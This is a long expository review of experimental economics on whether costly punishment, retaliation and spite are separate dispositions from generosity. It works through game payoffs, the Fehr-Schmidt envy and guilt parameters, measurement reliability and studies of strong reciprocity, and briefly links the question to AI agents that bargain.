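# Costly punishment, retaliation and spite as dispositions separate from generosity, in people and in AI agents

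## Games, terms and what it means for two dispositions to be separate

In costly punishment, retaliation and spite, one party harms another, often at a loss to itself. Economists and psychologists study these behaviours in small games played for real money, and they use the same games to measure generosity and cooperation. In everyday talk, people tend to treat the two groups of behaviour as opposites and expect a kind person both to give and to forgive. In many theoretical models, by contrast, the people who cooperate also punish cheats.

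Suppose someone receives 20 tokens, gives 10 of them to a stranger, and a few minutes later pays 3 tokens to take 9 from a rival. The second act is out of character on the everyday view, but on the theorists' view it is what a cooperator would do if the rival had cheated. If giving and harming are separate dispositions, the gift does not help predict the attack, and the combination is not surprising. This matters for AI agents that bargain and share resources, because a developer who has seen a model share generously may want to know what that predicts about its behavior in a conflict.

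### The games

Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, describe the rules and typical results of the standard games. In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to split a sum of money with a recipient, who has no say. Dictators give about 30% on average. Roughly a third give nothing, a third give some but less than half, and the rest give half or more.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each earns 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator earns 1. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. About 47% of players cooperate, though the rate ranged from 5% to 97% across studies.

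In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers offer around 40% of the sum. Responders hardly ever reject offers of 40% or more and almost always reject offers below 10%. Many researchers treat rejection as punishment because it costs the responder a little and the proposer a lot.

In the trust game, an investor sends some money to a trustee. The experimenter triples that money, and the trustee returns as much of it as she likes. Investors typically send half of what they have, and trustees return about 37% of the tripled sum, so an investor who sends 10 tokens gets back about 11.

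Third-party punishment adds an observer to one of these games. The observer has her own money, loses nothing from the players' choices, and may pay to reduce a player's earnings. In *Third-party punishment and social norms*, Fehr and Fischbacher found that almost two-thirds of observers paid to punish a dictator's unfair split, and that they punished more the further the split was from the norm.

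### One public goods round in numbers

The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. In the version Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) ran for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, four players each hold 20 tokens and decide, anonymously and at the same time, how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so someone who contributes one token gets 0.4 back, while the group as a whole receives 1.6.

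If all four players put in everything, the pot holds 80 and each earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three put in everything and the fourth puts in nothing, the pot holds 60 and each player receives 24, so the contributors finish with 24 and the free rider, who kept 20, finishes with 44.

In the punishment stage that follows, the players see what the others contributed, and each may spend up to 10 tokens to reduce the earnings of any other player. Each token spent removes three. If one contributor spends 3 tokens on the free rider, her earnings fall to 21 and his fall to 35. If all three contributors do so, he ends with 17, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing like the rest.

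The punisher's 3 tokens also cut the free rider's lead over her from 20 tokens to 14. A player would make that payment whether she wanted to teach him a lesson, was merely angry, or could not stand to be behind. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, point out that laboratory games often have this ambiguity because harming someone usually costs the punisher less than it costs the target. The free rider can also punish a contributor. If he spends 3 tokens, he falls from 44 to 41 and she falls from 24 to 15, so his lead grows from 20 to 26. Herrmann and colleagues call it antisocial punishment when a player punishes someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did.

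Repetition also affects how we interpret punishment. Herrmann and colleagues had the same four people play ten rounds, so a punisher could hope to profit later if a free rider started contributing, which isn't possible in a single-round game.

### Four terms for harm

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce someone else's, for any reason. For example, an observer might spend 2 tokens to remove 2 from a stingy dictator, hoping he will treat the next recipient better. The dictator never harmed her, the difference between their payoffs doesn't change, and she wants him to lose tokens only to change his behavior.

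Negative reciprocity, or retaliation, means harming someone in response to harm or unfairness received from them. It need not cost the retaliator anything. In one variant of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer keeps her own share while the proposer loses his. If she rejects a 9-to-1 split proposed by a person but would accept the same split drawn by a lottery, she is retaliating. A simple dislike of having less than the other player can't explain her choice, because it would lead her to reject the lottery's split too.

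Spite is a willingness to bear a cost to make someone else worse off, as an end in itself and without need of provocation. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) distinguish punishers from spiteful people by motive. A punisher harms the target to change what they do next, whereas a spiteful person's goal is the harm itself. In money-burning games, players can pay to destroy each other's earnings. A player who secretly pays 1 token to destroy 1 token belonging to a stranger, who has done nothing to her and whom she will never meet again, is not retaliating and gains no advantage over the stranger, since both lose the same amount. Her act still counts as costly punishment, because that term describes only the behaviour, for which spite is one possible motive.

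Relative-payoff concern means caring about both one's own payoff and the gap between it and another person's. For example, a dictator earns 10 tokens whatever she does and decides only how many a stranger gets, from 0 to 20. She picks 9 because she wants to stay just ahead. The choice costs her nothing, the stranger has not harmed her, and a spiteful person would have picked 0.

Varying the price of harm can help distinguish spite from a wish to lead. Paying 1 token to remove 3 from another player puts the payer 2 tokens further ahead, so both motives favour it. Paying 1 to remove 1 leaves the gap unchanged, and paying 2 to remove 1 shifts it by 1 token against the payer. A player who cares only about her own payoff and her lead would refuse both of these trades, but a spiteful player might accept them. Most punishment stages use only the one-for-three price, so they can't be used to distinguish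 the two motives.

Stinginess is also ambiguous. Thielmann and colleagues note that a dictator who keeps everything may be greedy, competitive or spiteful, and they recommend combining games to find out which. A player who keeps every token when giving is expensive, but gives the stranger the maximum when giving is free, is greedy rather than spiteful. Low generosity is therefore weak evidence of a wish to harm.

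### Correlations, factors and loadings

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how far people who score high on one task also score high on another. At +1 the two scores rise together in a straight line, at −1 one falls as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation between them. The figures in this table are invented:

| Task | Giving | Contributing | Punishing | Rejecting | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 |
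|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving (dictator game) | 1 | 0.49 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Contributing (public goods game) | 0.49 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Punishing (public goods game) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Rejecting (ultimatum game) | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

People who give more also tend to contribute more, and people who punish more tend to reject more offers, but giving and contributing have almost no correlation with punishing and rejecting. A factor is a dimension that a researcher infers from clusters like these, and a loading is how strongly one behaviour goes with the factor. When the factors are unrelated and each task loads on only one, multiplying the loadings of two tasks on the same factor gives their correlation, which is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for giving and contributing and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for punishing and rejecting. The researcher chooses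 each factor's name, and could call the second one "norm enforcement", "vengefulness" or "spite" without changing the arithmetic.

Calling giving and punishing "unrelated" makes a different prediction from calling them "opposed". If they had a correlation of −0.5, a single dimension could run from kind to harsh, with giving loading positively on it and punishing negatively. At a correlation of zero there are two dimensions, and knowing a person's place on one doesn't help predict her place on the other.

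If generosity and punitiveness have a correlation of zero, about 25 of every 100 people will be in both the more generous half and the more punitive half. Assuming both traits follow a normal distribution, that number falls to about 17 at a correlation of −0.5 and rises to about 33 at +0.5. So a person who shares her windfall and then attacks a rival would be ordinary if the correlation were zero, and not especially rare even at −0.5. Raihani and Bshary find something close to the zero case in their review of cooperation and punishment.

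A task that makes participants choose between generosity and spite cannot show whether the two are separate dispositions. Watson and colleagues gave each participant one slider, which ran from paying to lower a partner's score, through doing nothing, to paying to raise it. That design suited their question, which was how seeing other people's spite or altruism affects behaviour. But a participant could not choose both at once, so testing whether they are separate requires measuring them on different occasions or towards different partners.

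Researchers call it a dissociation when two behaviours vary independently across people. They also use the word when the same cause affects the two behaviours differently, for instance if hiding players' identities reduced giving but had no effect on punishing. Evidence for this second kind comes from experiments and doesn't require measuring how the behaviours correlate across people.

### Why a weak correlation proves little by itself

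Every score in a game contains noise. A player misreads the instructions, or is in a bad mood that day. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for none. Noise in either task pulls the correlation between them towards zero, and *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

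observed r = true r × √(reliability of first task × reliability of second task)

Suppose that generosity and punitiveness really correlate at 0.6, and that the two tasks measuring them have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, which is about 0.55. With these tasks, even a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.55, and a correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.33. A reader who sees 0.33 may well conclude that the two dispositions are mostly distinct, even though the true correlation is nearly twice as large.

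*Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* cites reliabilities this low, 0.46 to 0.66 on retest, for two common laboratory tests of attention. At those values, an observed correlation of about 0.3 corresponds to a true one of about 0.5. These tests are not economic games, but there is reason to expect low reliability from any task that became popular because it works on nearly everyone. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, explain that measures that dependably produce an effect within a group tend to have low retest reliability. Part of the reason is that reliability depends on how much people differ as well as on how noisy the task is (*Reliability and statistical power*). For example, almost every responder rejects an ultimatum offer of 5%, so the rejection barely distinguishes one responder from another.

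The choice of participants has the same effect. Herrmann and colleagues recruited undergraduates of similar age and social background in every city. This was sensible for comparing cities, but it would be a handicap in a study of individual differences, because correlations are harder to detect when participants vary less.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square-root term reverses the shrinkage. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker passes on the advice that this helps to show whether a low correlation comes from measurement error or from a real lack of relation, and the warning that it is no substitute for precise measurement. The correction also magnifies chance error. With the same two reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.05 corrects to only 0.09, which makes the two dispositions look separate. But with a sample of 100 people, the 95% range around the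 corrected figure runs from roughly −0.27 to 0.45. With 1,000 people it narrows to between about −0.02 and 0.20, which makes the case for separation much stronger.

The best protection against mistaking noise for separateness is to measure each disposition with two tasks, as in the invented table. Noise that is independent from task to task can only shrink a correlation. In the table, giving and contributing correlate at 0.49, and punishing and rejecting at 0.48, so the four tasks cannot be very unreliable. By the formula, a true correlation of 0.6 between the two dispositions would produce correlations across the pairs of about 0.29 on average, or higher, but the largest in the table is 0.04. The argument is weaker when the paired tasks look alike, because a player who misunderstands one will probably misunderstand the other, and shared mistakes raise the correlation between them.

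## Envy and guilt in models of inequity aversion

The best-known mathematical model of fairness describes each person with two numbers, one for how much she minds having less than someone else and one for how much she minds having more. The first number determines whether she rejects a low offer, and the second determines whether she shares a windfall. The model therefore allows generosity and retaliation to vary separately, but whether they do in real people depends on how the two numbers are correlated.

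Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed the model. For two players, the utility of player i, meaning how good an outcome is by her own lights, is:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is her own payoff and xⱼ is the other player's. If she is behind, only the α term counts, and if she is ahead, only the β term does. Someone with α = 0.5 who gets 10 tokens while the other player gets 16 is 6 behind, so her utility is 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7. Economists call α the envy parameter and β the guilt parameter, although they infer both from choices, not feelings.

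### Two thresholds and two agents

While a dictator is ahead, each token she gives away narrows the gap by two, which is worth 2β to her. If β is above 1/2, this is worth more than the token she loses, so she keeps giving until the split is equal. She stops there because giving another token would both lose her the token and put her behind. If β is below 1/2, she gives nothing.

In the ultimatum game, let s be the share that the proposer offers, with s below one half. If the responder accepts, she gets s, the proposer gets 1 − s, and she is behind by 1 − 2s. Her utility is s − α(1 − 2s). If she rejects, both get nothing and her utility is zero. She therefore rejects when s − α(1 − 2s) is negative, which rearranges to:

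s < α / (1 + 2α)

A responder with α = 1 rejects any offer below a third of the total. This threshold rises with α but never reaches one half. It does not depend on β, because a responder who receives a low offer is never ahead.

Suppose two agents, Ada and Ben, both have β = 0.6, but Ada has α = 0.8 and Ben has α = 0. As dictators with 20 tokens, each would get a utility of 20 − 0.6 × 20 = 8 from keeping everything and 10 from an equal split, so both give half. If a proposer offers each of them 6 tokens out of 20, accepting would give Ada a utility of 6 − 0.8 × 8 = −0.4, so she rejects the offer, as she would any offer below about 31% of the total. Ben's utility from the same offer is 6, so he accepts it, as he would any offer above zero.

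Ada and Ben also differ in costly punishment, although they share in the same way. Someone who is behind one richer player will pay a token if doing so removes at least (1 + α)/α tokens from that player, which is 2.25 for Ada. She would therefore pay one token to remove three, a common rate in punishment experiments, while Ben would not pay a token however many that removed.

The model implies that dictators give either nothing or half, but many give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this and suggest letting the dislike of being ahead grow more steeply as the gap widens, so that a dictator may stop giving before the split is equal. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) estimated such a model, with separate curves for being ahead and being behind.

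The model also cannot represent spite in the strict sense. No values of α and β would lead a player to pay 1 token to destroy 1 of someone else's, as a spiteful player might. A negative β would describe someone who enjoys being ahead, but that is a concern about relative payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt believed such people exist but excluded negative values because these people would hardly affect the outcomes of the games they studied.

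### An assumption that ties giving to rejecting

Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β because people seem to treat falling behind as a loss. They cite a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, in which participants ranked being behind well below being equal and were less bothered by being ahead.

Ben breaks this assumption. Anyone generous enough to split equally has β above 1/2, so under the assumption she also has α above 1/2 and rejects at least all offers below 25%. The assumption therefore rules out a generous person who never retaliates, though it allows a stingy person who retaliates fiercely, with α = 4 and β = 0.

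Fehr and Schmidt tied the two parameters together even more tightly in one calculation. Their explanation of why punishment sustains contributions to a public good relies on people who contribute when others do and punish those who don't. To work out how often a random group of four would contain enough of these people, they assumed that α and β were perfectly correlated, so that everyone with a high α also had a high β. Under this assumption, which they called "clearly not fully realistic", 61% of groups would have enough. If α and β are instead independent, with the same share of people at each value, only about 24% would.

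### Measuring both parameters in the same person

Fehr and Schmidt had to guess the correlation between envy and guilt because their data on different games came from different people. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, had 72 students at a British university play four two-player games, with £20 at stake in the simplest case. The students learned nothing about other people's choices until the end, when the experimenters picked one game at random and paid them for it.

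The envy parameter, α, came from the ultimatum game. Each student said whether she would accept or reject every whole-pound offer from £0 to £20. A student who rejected £5 and accepted £6 must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting some offer between those amounts. Taking that offer to be £5.50 gives α = 5.5/(20 − 11), or about 0.61.

An ordinary dictator game would show only whether the guilt parameter, β, is above or below 1/2. The researchers therefore gave each student 21 choices between £20 for herself with nothing for the other person, and an equal payment to both that rose from £0 to £20 each. A student who switches to the equal payment at £10 each is indifferent at about £9.50. She would give up £10.50 to remove a £20 gap, so her β is 10.5/20, or about 0.53.

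Eleven students switched back and forth, which left 61 with a usable value for each parameter. The rank correlation between α and β was −0.03. Twenty-three of the 61 had α below β, as Ben does. With so few people, the 95% range around the correlation runs from roughly −0.28 to 0.22, which rules out a strong link but not a modest one.

Blanco and colleagues then used each student's α and β to predict her other choices, which were her offer as an ultimatum proposer, her contribution to a two-person public good, and her moves in a prisoner's dilemma in which one player chooses first and the other responds. The table compares the number of students predicted to make each choice with the number who made it, and shows whether they were the same students.

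| Choice | Students whose parameters pointed to it | Students who made it | Of those predicted | Of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect after the first mover cooperates | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

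In the first three rows the group totals are close enough that the researchers could not reject the model, but knowing a student's parameters barely helped to predict what she would do. For example, 17 students contributed nothing, against a prediction of 20, yet only 7 of them were among the 20. The last row is the reverse. The total is far off, but students with a low β really were more likely to exploit a cooperative partner. (The first row omits two students who offered more than half, and the first-mover prediction assumes that players know how β is distributed among the others.)

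A model with envious and guilty types can thus fit a population's average behaviour and still be wrong about individuals. A good fit does not show that the people who punish are also the people who share. In this experiment, a student's rejection threshold had almost no correlation with her choices in the modified dictator game, her public contribution or her first move in the prisoner's dilemma. It did correlate at 0.40 with her own offer as a proposer. Blanco and colleagues suggest that people who would reject a low offer expect others to do the same and so offer more, though the correlation could also reflect generosity.

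### Later estimates

Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter (2015), in *Stated and Revealed Inequality Aversion in Three Subject Pools*, repeated the two measurements with 717 people. They recruited students in Nottingham and Izmir and American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Among those who gave consistent answers, the correlation between α and β was −0.09. The correlation was indistinguishable from zero in both student groups and slightly negative among the American workers. In each group, more than half had α below β, so Ben's pattern was more common.

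Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 289 estimates of the envy and guilt parameters from 40 articles. Across the 140 pairs of estimates that covered both parameters, the correlation between them was 0.04. This is weaker evidence that envy and guilt are unrelated than it looks, because each pair summarises a whole group of participants, and two traits could be unrelated across groups but closely related within them. However, Nunnari and Pozzi report that their result agrees with six earlier papers, including those by Blanco and colleagues and by Beranek and colleagues.

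Nunnari and Pozzi's dataset includes four studies with representative samples of Danish, Dutch or German adults, two by Bellemare and his co-authors and two co-written by Rudolf Kerschbamer. Samples this varied would be ideal for testing whether the same people score high on both α and β. But none of the studies in the dataset provided the covariance, which measures how the two parameters vary together, so Nunnari and Pozzi couldn't analyse them jointly. They could take only the size of each parameter from the large samples.

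The clearest positive correlation between envy and guilt comes from ratings. Beranek and colleagues also asked their participants to imagine disputes over money and rate their satisfaction with various divisions of it. They fitted an envy and a guilt parameter to each person's 84 ratings, and the two correlated at 0.38. For around four in five people, stated envy was at least as large as stated guilt, as Fehr and Schmidt assumed. Diaz, Houser and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences Using Stated Satisfaction*, likewise found more envy than guilt when participants rated payments in which their own earnings stayed constant.

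The 0.38 correlation between envy and guilt probably overstates the link. Both parameters come from the same ratings on an 11-point scale, so participants who use the whole scale will tend to score higher on both than those who stay near the middle. Participants also give up no money by rating an offer badly. Someone can resent a low offer and still take the money, and predicting retaliation requires knowing whether they would take it. Stated and revealed envy correlated at only 0.13 in the pooled data, compared with 0.28 for guilt.

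### Noise, reciprocity or independence

Measurement noise could explain a correlation near zero, and there is some evidence for it. Over half the Izmir students gave inconsistent answers in at least one of the two tasks, and revealed envy predicts little else about a person. But in the pooled data of Beranek and colleagues, the 95% range for the correlation runs from about −0.17 to just below zero. Even if each task had a reliability of only 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.15, well outside that range. The guilt measure also cannot be only noise, since it correlated at 0.34 with returning a partner's cooperation in Blanco and colleagues' experiment.

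Reciprocity is a more serious problem for the name "envy". A responder may reject a low offer because she would get less than the proposer, or because someone chose to treat her badly, and α does not separate the two reasons. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this, calling the parameters compatible with a "reduced-form concern for intentions". They cite an experiment by Sally Blount in which responders demanded more when a proposer had chosen the split than when a random device had.

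Nunnari and Pozzi found the same kind of difference between studies. Estimates of α averaged 0.63 in games where the other player also makes choices, and 0.12 in tasks where one person alone decides what both will get. Kerschbamer's equality-equivalence test is a task of the second type. The participant chooses between equal and unequal payments to herself and a passive partner, and the unequal payments put her ahead in some choices and behind in others. Because the partner makes no offer, she has none to resent. The gap suggests that much of what researchers measure as envy in the ultimatum game is retaliation, although the studies also differed in other ways.

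In a single experiment, reported in *Inequity aversion revisited*, Yang, Onderstal and Schram (2016) found that the model predicted individuals' choices better than earlier work had suggested, but much less well when participants could reciprocate each other's actions. They infer that parameters estimated in settings with reciprocity are biased. This bias may partly explain why Blanco and colleagues had so little success predicting individuals' choices.

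If α also reflects reciprocity, this could hide a real link between disliking being behind and disliking being ahead. One of the six papers that Nunnari and Pozzi cite, by Morishima and colleagues, uses a model with separate parameters for reciprocity, and its results are also consistent with no clear relation. The mixture matters less for the relation between generosity and retaliation. An α estimated from rejections is a poor measure of envy, but it measures willingness to retaliate against a low offer fairly directly, and that willingness has almost no correlation with sharing.

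The guilt parameter is also ambiguous. A person who only wants the largest total payment, and doesn't care who gets it, would accept every offer in the ultimatum game, because rejection destroys money. In the modified dictator game she would switch to equal payments at about £10 each, where the total passes £20. She would score α = 0 and β of about 0.5, close to Ben's scores, though she feels neither envy nor guilt. The most common switching point among Blanco and colleagues' students was also £10.

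The best reading of these experiments is therefore that envy and guilt are independent in behaviour, though it is less certain that the underlying motives are. The main weakness of this reading is that each parameter is estimated from only one task, and people can harm others in ways besides rejecting an offer and be kind in ways besides giving up £20.

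## Whether people who give and contribute also punish

The theory of strong reciprocity has led many economists and biologists to expect the same people to be generous and to punish. According to this theory, some people cooperate with anyone who does the same and accept a loss to punish anyone who doesn't, even among strangers they will never meet again. Guala's *Reciprocity* contrasts it with weak reciprocity, in which people cooperate for long-term benefits and deter free riders with methods that require little sacrifice.

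The best-known experimental support comes from Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, who in 2002 had participants play a public goods game with different people in each round, so a punisher could not profit if a free rider later started contributing. Many participants punished anyway. Cooperation flourished when they could punish and broke down when they couldn't. Fehr and Gächter concluded that participants punished because of negative emotions towards free riders.

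Punishing a free rider is itself a kind of contribution. In the version of the game described earlier, a free rider who responds to punishment by contributing his 20 tokens adds 8 tokens to the earnings of each of the other three people in his next group. The punisher paid to bring about this gain, and people who never punish benefit from it for free. Someone who won't pay into the common pot therefore seems unlikely to pay for punishment.

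Theorists have built a link between cooperating and punishing into their models. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, point out that several economic models use a single number for how strongly a person reciprocates both kindness and harm. Someone with a value of zero neither cooperates nor punishes unless they gain from it. Evolutionary models often include selfish players, cooperators who don't punish, and strong reciprocators who cooperate and punish, but leave out players who punish without cooperating.

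The theory therefore predicts that people who cooperate more will also punish more in games where neither brings a later reward. Fehr and Gächter's main result doesn't test this, because punishment could keep contributions high regardless of who did the punishing.

### The cooperative phenotype

In 2014, Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand published a study of over 1,400 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. People who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and their choices were fairly stable when they played again about 124 days later. The researchers called this general tendency to cooperate the "cooperative phenotype". It did not correlate with punishing people who broke norms of fairness.

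*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) compared these American data with games played by a representative panel of Norwegians. In both countries, people who had kept everything in the first set of games cooperated less in the second, at a rate of about 30% in Norway and 21% in the United States, compared with roughly 50% for people who had first given or contributed part of their money.

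The Norwegian games also measured punishment. Participants decided how much of 1,000 kroner to share with a stranger, and then how much to take from whichever of three randomly chosen participants had kept the most. The table shows the correlations between tasks.

| | Giving (dictator game) | Contributing (public goods game) | Cooperating (prisoner's dilemma) | Sharing (dictator game with punishment) |
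|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing | 0.22 | | | |
| Cooperating | 0.05 | 0.13 | | |
| Sharing | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.12 | |
| Punishing | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

People who punished also shared more in the punishment game, but punishing had almost no correlation with the other three cooperative choices. Reigstad and colleagues suggest that punishers expect others to punish too, and so share more in that game to avoid being punished.

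This evidence is weaker than the size of the panel suggests. More than 5,000 Norwegians played the dictator game, but only 211 also had a punishment score, and only 95 people had scores for both contributing and punishing. The 95% range for the correlation between contributing and punishing runs from about −0.16 to 0.25, so that correlation could be as strong as the one between contributing and giving. Punishment was also free in this game, so a selfish person had no reason to hold back, whereas strong reciprocity is a theory about who will pay to punish.

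### Rejections and real-world altruism

Rejecting an ultimatum offer costs the responder money. In a series of experiments reported in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012), Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues compared participants' rejections with their behaviour in the dictator game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. They found no correlation between rejecting unfair offers and prosocial behaviour in any of these games. Even people who returned a kindness by repaying an investor's trust were no more likely than others to reject. Participants' answers to questions afterwards suggested that they rejected low offers to avoid accepting an inferior status.

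In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found that adults who had shown extraordinary altruism in real life punished unfair ultimatum offers no more often than a control group. Participants who scored higher on a self-report altruism scale did punish more. But the extraordinary altruists scored no higher on that scale than the controls, and earlier research had linked the scale to what peers thought of a person, not to the person's behaviour.

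Survey research cited by Weber and colleagues suggests a similar separation, since people's tendency to repay kindness was unrelated to their tendency to repay harm.

### Free riders who punish

In many public goods experiments, including Fehr and Gächter's, contributors tended to be the ones who punished free riders. Weber and colleagues argue that this pattern may be misleading because contributions don't reliably show a person's disposition. Someone willing to match others' contributions may give nothing because she expects them to give nothing, and a selfish person may give a lot because he fears punishment.

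The researchers therefore measured disposition separately, by asking 184 students in Nottingham how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half the students gave more when others gave more, and the researchers classed them as conditional cooperators. Another 27%, classed as free riders, would give nothing whatever the others did. The researchers set aside the students who fitted neither description.

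The students then played a single round with new partners. In groups that couldn't punish, conditional cooperators contributed 7.4 of their 20 tokens on average and free riders 1.9. When punishment was possible, free riders contributed nearly as much as conditional cooperators. Free riders also paid to punish people who had contributed less than them about as often as conditional cooperators did, and reported similar levels of anger. Weber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 272 students and varied the price of punishment, so that each token spent took either three tokens or one from the person punished.

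*Cooperation and Punishment* (Albrecht, Kube and Traxler, 2016) provides the clearest evidence for a link. The researchers sorted 628 participants in Bonn into conditional cooperators, free riders and others by much the same method. They then showed each participant 11 sets of contributions by three other players and asked how much she would spend on punishing each player. Only one set was real and the rest were hypothetical, but participants didn't know which was real, so any answer might cost them money. The researchers counted a participant as a punisher if she spent reliably more on punishing low contributors than high ones.

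| Experiment | Tokens removed per token spent | Conditional cooperators who punished | Free riders who punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues, first experiment | 2 | 44% of 39 | 57% of 7 |
| Weber and colleagues, second experiment | 3 | 60% of 62 | 71% of 17 |
| Weber and colleagues, second experiment | 1 | 29% of 56 | 39% of 23 |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 3 | 55% of 382 | 32% of 130 |

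(The group sizes in the first three rows follow from the percentages and test statistics that Weber and colleagues report.)

In the three Nottingham comparisons combined, free riders punished about 11 percentage points more often than conditional cooperators, with a 95% range from about 4 points less often to 27 points more often. In Bonn, free riders punished 23 points less often, with a range of about 14 to 33 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between Nottingham and Bonn.

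A better explanation may be that the comparisons include different free riders. The Nottingham figures cover only participants who met someone who had contributed less than they had. This excludes about half of the free riders, who contributed nothing and so could not meet anyone who had contributed less. The Bonn researchers gave everyone the same kind of punishment decisions, including free riders who had contributed nothing and so had no reason to feel exploited.

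This explanation fits Weber and colleagues' own account, in which people who are willing to exploit others still get angry when someone exploits them. It also fits a companion paper by Albrecht and Traxler, who found that for most punishers, the relation between a player's contribution and the punishment changed at the punisher's own contribution. If this explanation is right, whether someone punishes depends more on what she has just contributed than on her general willingness to cooperate. Researchers could test it by comparing how much free riders and conditional cooperators punish when they have contributed the same amount.

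Careless answers may also have strengthened the link between cooperating and punishing in Bonn. A participant had to enter zero for all 21 possible contributions by the others to count as a free rider, and another 30 zeros to count as a non-punisher. Anyone who entered zeros just to finish quickly would have looked like a selfish person who neither cooperates nor punishes.

Even at face value, the link is modest, since the difference between 55% and 32% is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2. Strong reciprocity predicts that conditional cooperators punish and free riders do not. A third of all participants were conditional cooperators who punished, and 12% were free riders who never did. But 21% were conditional cooperators who never punished, and 6.5% were free riders who punished low contributors.

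How strongly people cooperated also poorly predicted how strongly they punished. Among the Bonn participants who both cooperated conditionally and punished, those who responded more to others' contributions did not punish low contributors much more steeply (the correlation was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Weber and colleagues likewise report in their supplementary information that conditional cooperators who followed others' contributions more consistently were no more likely to punish.

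Albrecht and colleagues also found that different characteristics predicted the two dispositions. Women were more likely than men to be conditional cooperators, while people who described themselves as reserved were more likely never to punish.

Punishers appear to matter at least as much as cooperators for how well a group does. Most of the Bonn participants later played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Over the last five rounds, groups with three or four punishers contributed an average of 17.2 tokens per person, compared with 14.9 in groups with three or four conditional cooperators. So Fehr and Gächter could be right that punishment sustains cooperation, even if many punishers are not especially cooperative.

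### Two kinds of punisher who cancel out

The correlation between generosity and punishment could also be near zero if generous people and the least generous both punish, while people in between rarely do. Generous people might punish to enforce fairness, and the least generous might punish because they hate having less than others. This table uses invented figures to compare that possibility with independence between generosity and punishment.

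| Tokens given as dictator, out of 20 | Share of people | Rejection rate if giving and rejecting are independent | Rejection rate if there are two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 46% | 60% |
| 5 | 40% | 46% | 25% |
| 10 | 30% | 46% | 60% |

The correlation between giving and rejecting is zero both when the two are independent and when two opposite groups cancel out, because it captures only straight-line relations. A researcher can tell these cases apart by comparing rejection rates at each level of giving, or by fitting a curve instead of a line. Rejection rates are flat across levels of giving if the two are independent, and form a U shape if there are two opposite groups.

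In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) found that people who gave nothing in a dictator game and people who gave half were both more likely than those in between to reject every ultimatum offer below half. They studied two Spanish samples, 754 adults representative of a city's population and 623 first-year students. Each participant divided €20 as a dictator and stated which ultimatum offers they would accept. Of the people who rejected every offer below half, about 70% had given half as dictators and about one in six had given nothing. Those who gave nothing and rejected every unequal offer made up about 8% of the city sample and 3% of the students.

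The dip in the middle of the U may partly reflect how rejection was measured. Someone counted as a rejecter only if she would turn down €8 out of €20. A person who gave €6 as a dictator and would reject €4 but accept €8 did not count, although she was willing to punish someone who offered her less than she gave.

Brañas-Garza and colleagues regard giving nothing and then rejecting a positive offer as a clear sign of "competitive spite", since a purely selfish person would take the money. But these choices are not clear evidence of spite as an end in itself, because someone who strongly dislikes having less than others and doesn't mind having more (a high envy parameter and a guilt parameter of zero) would make them too. So would someone who keeps what she can but resents a stingy offer.

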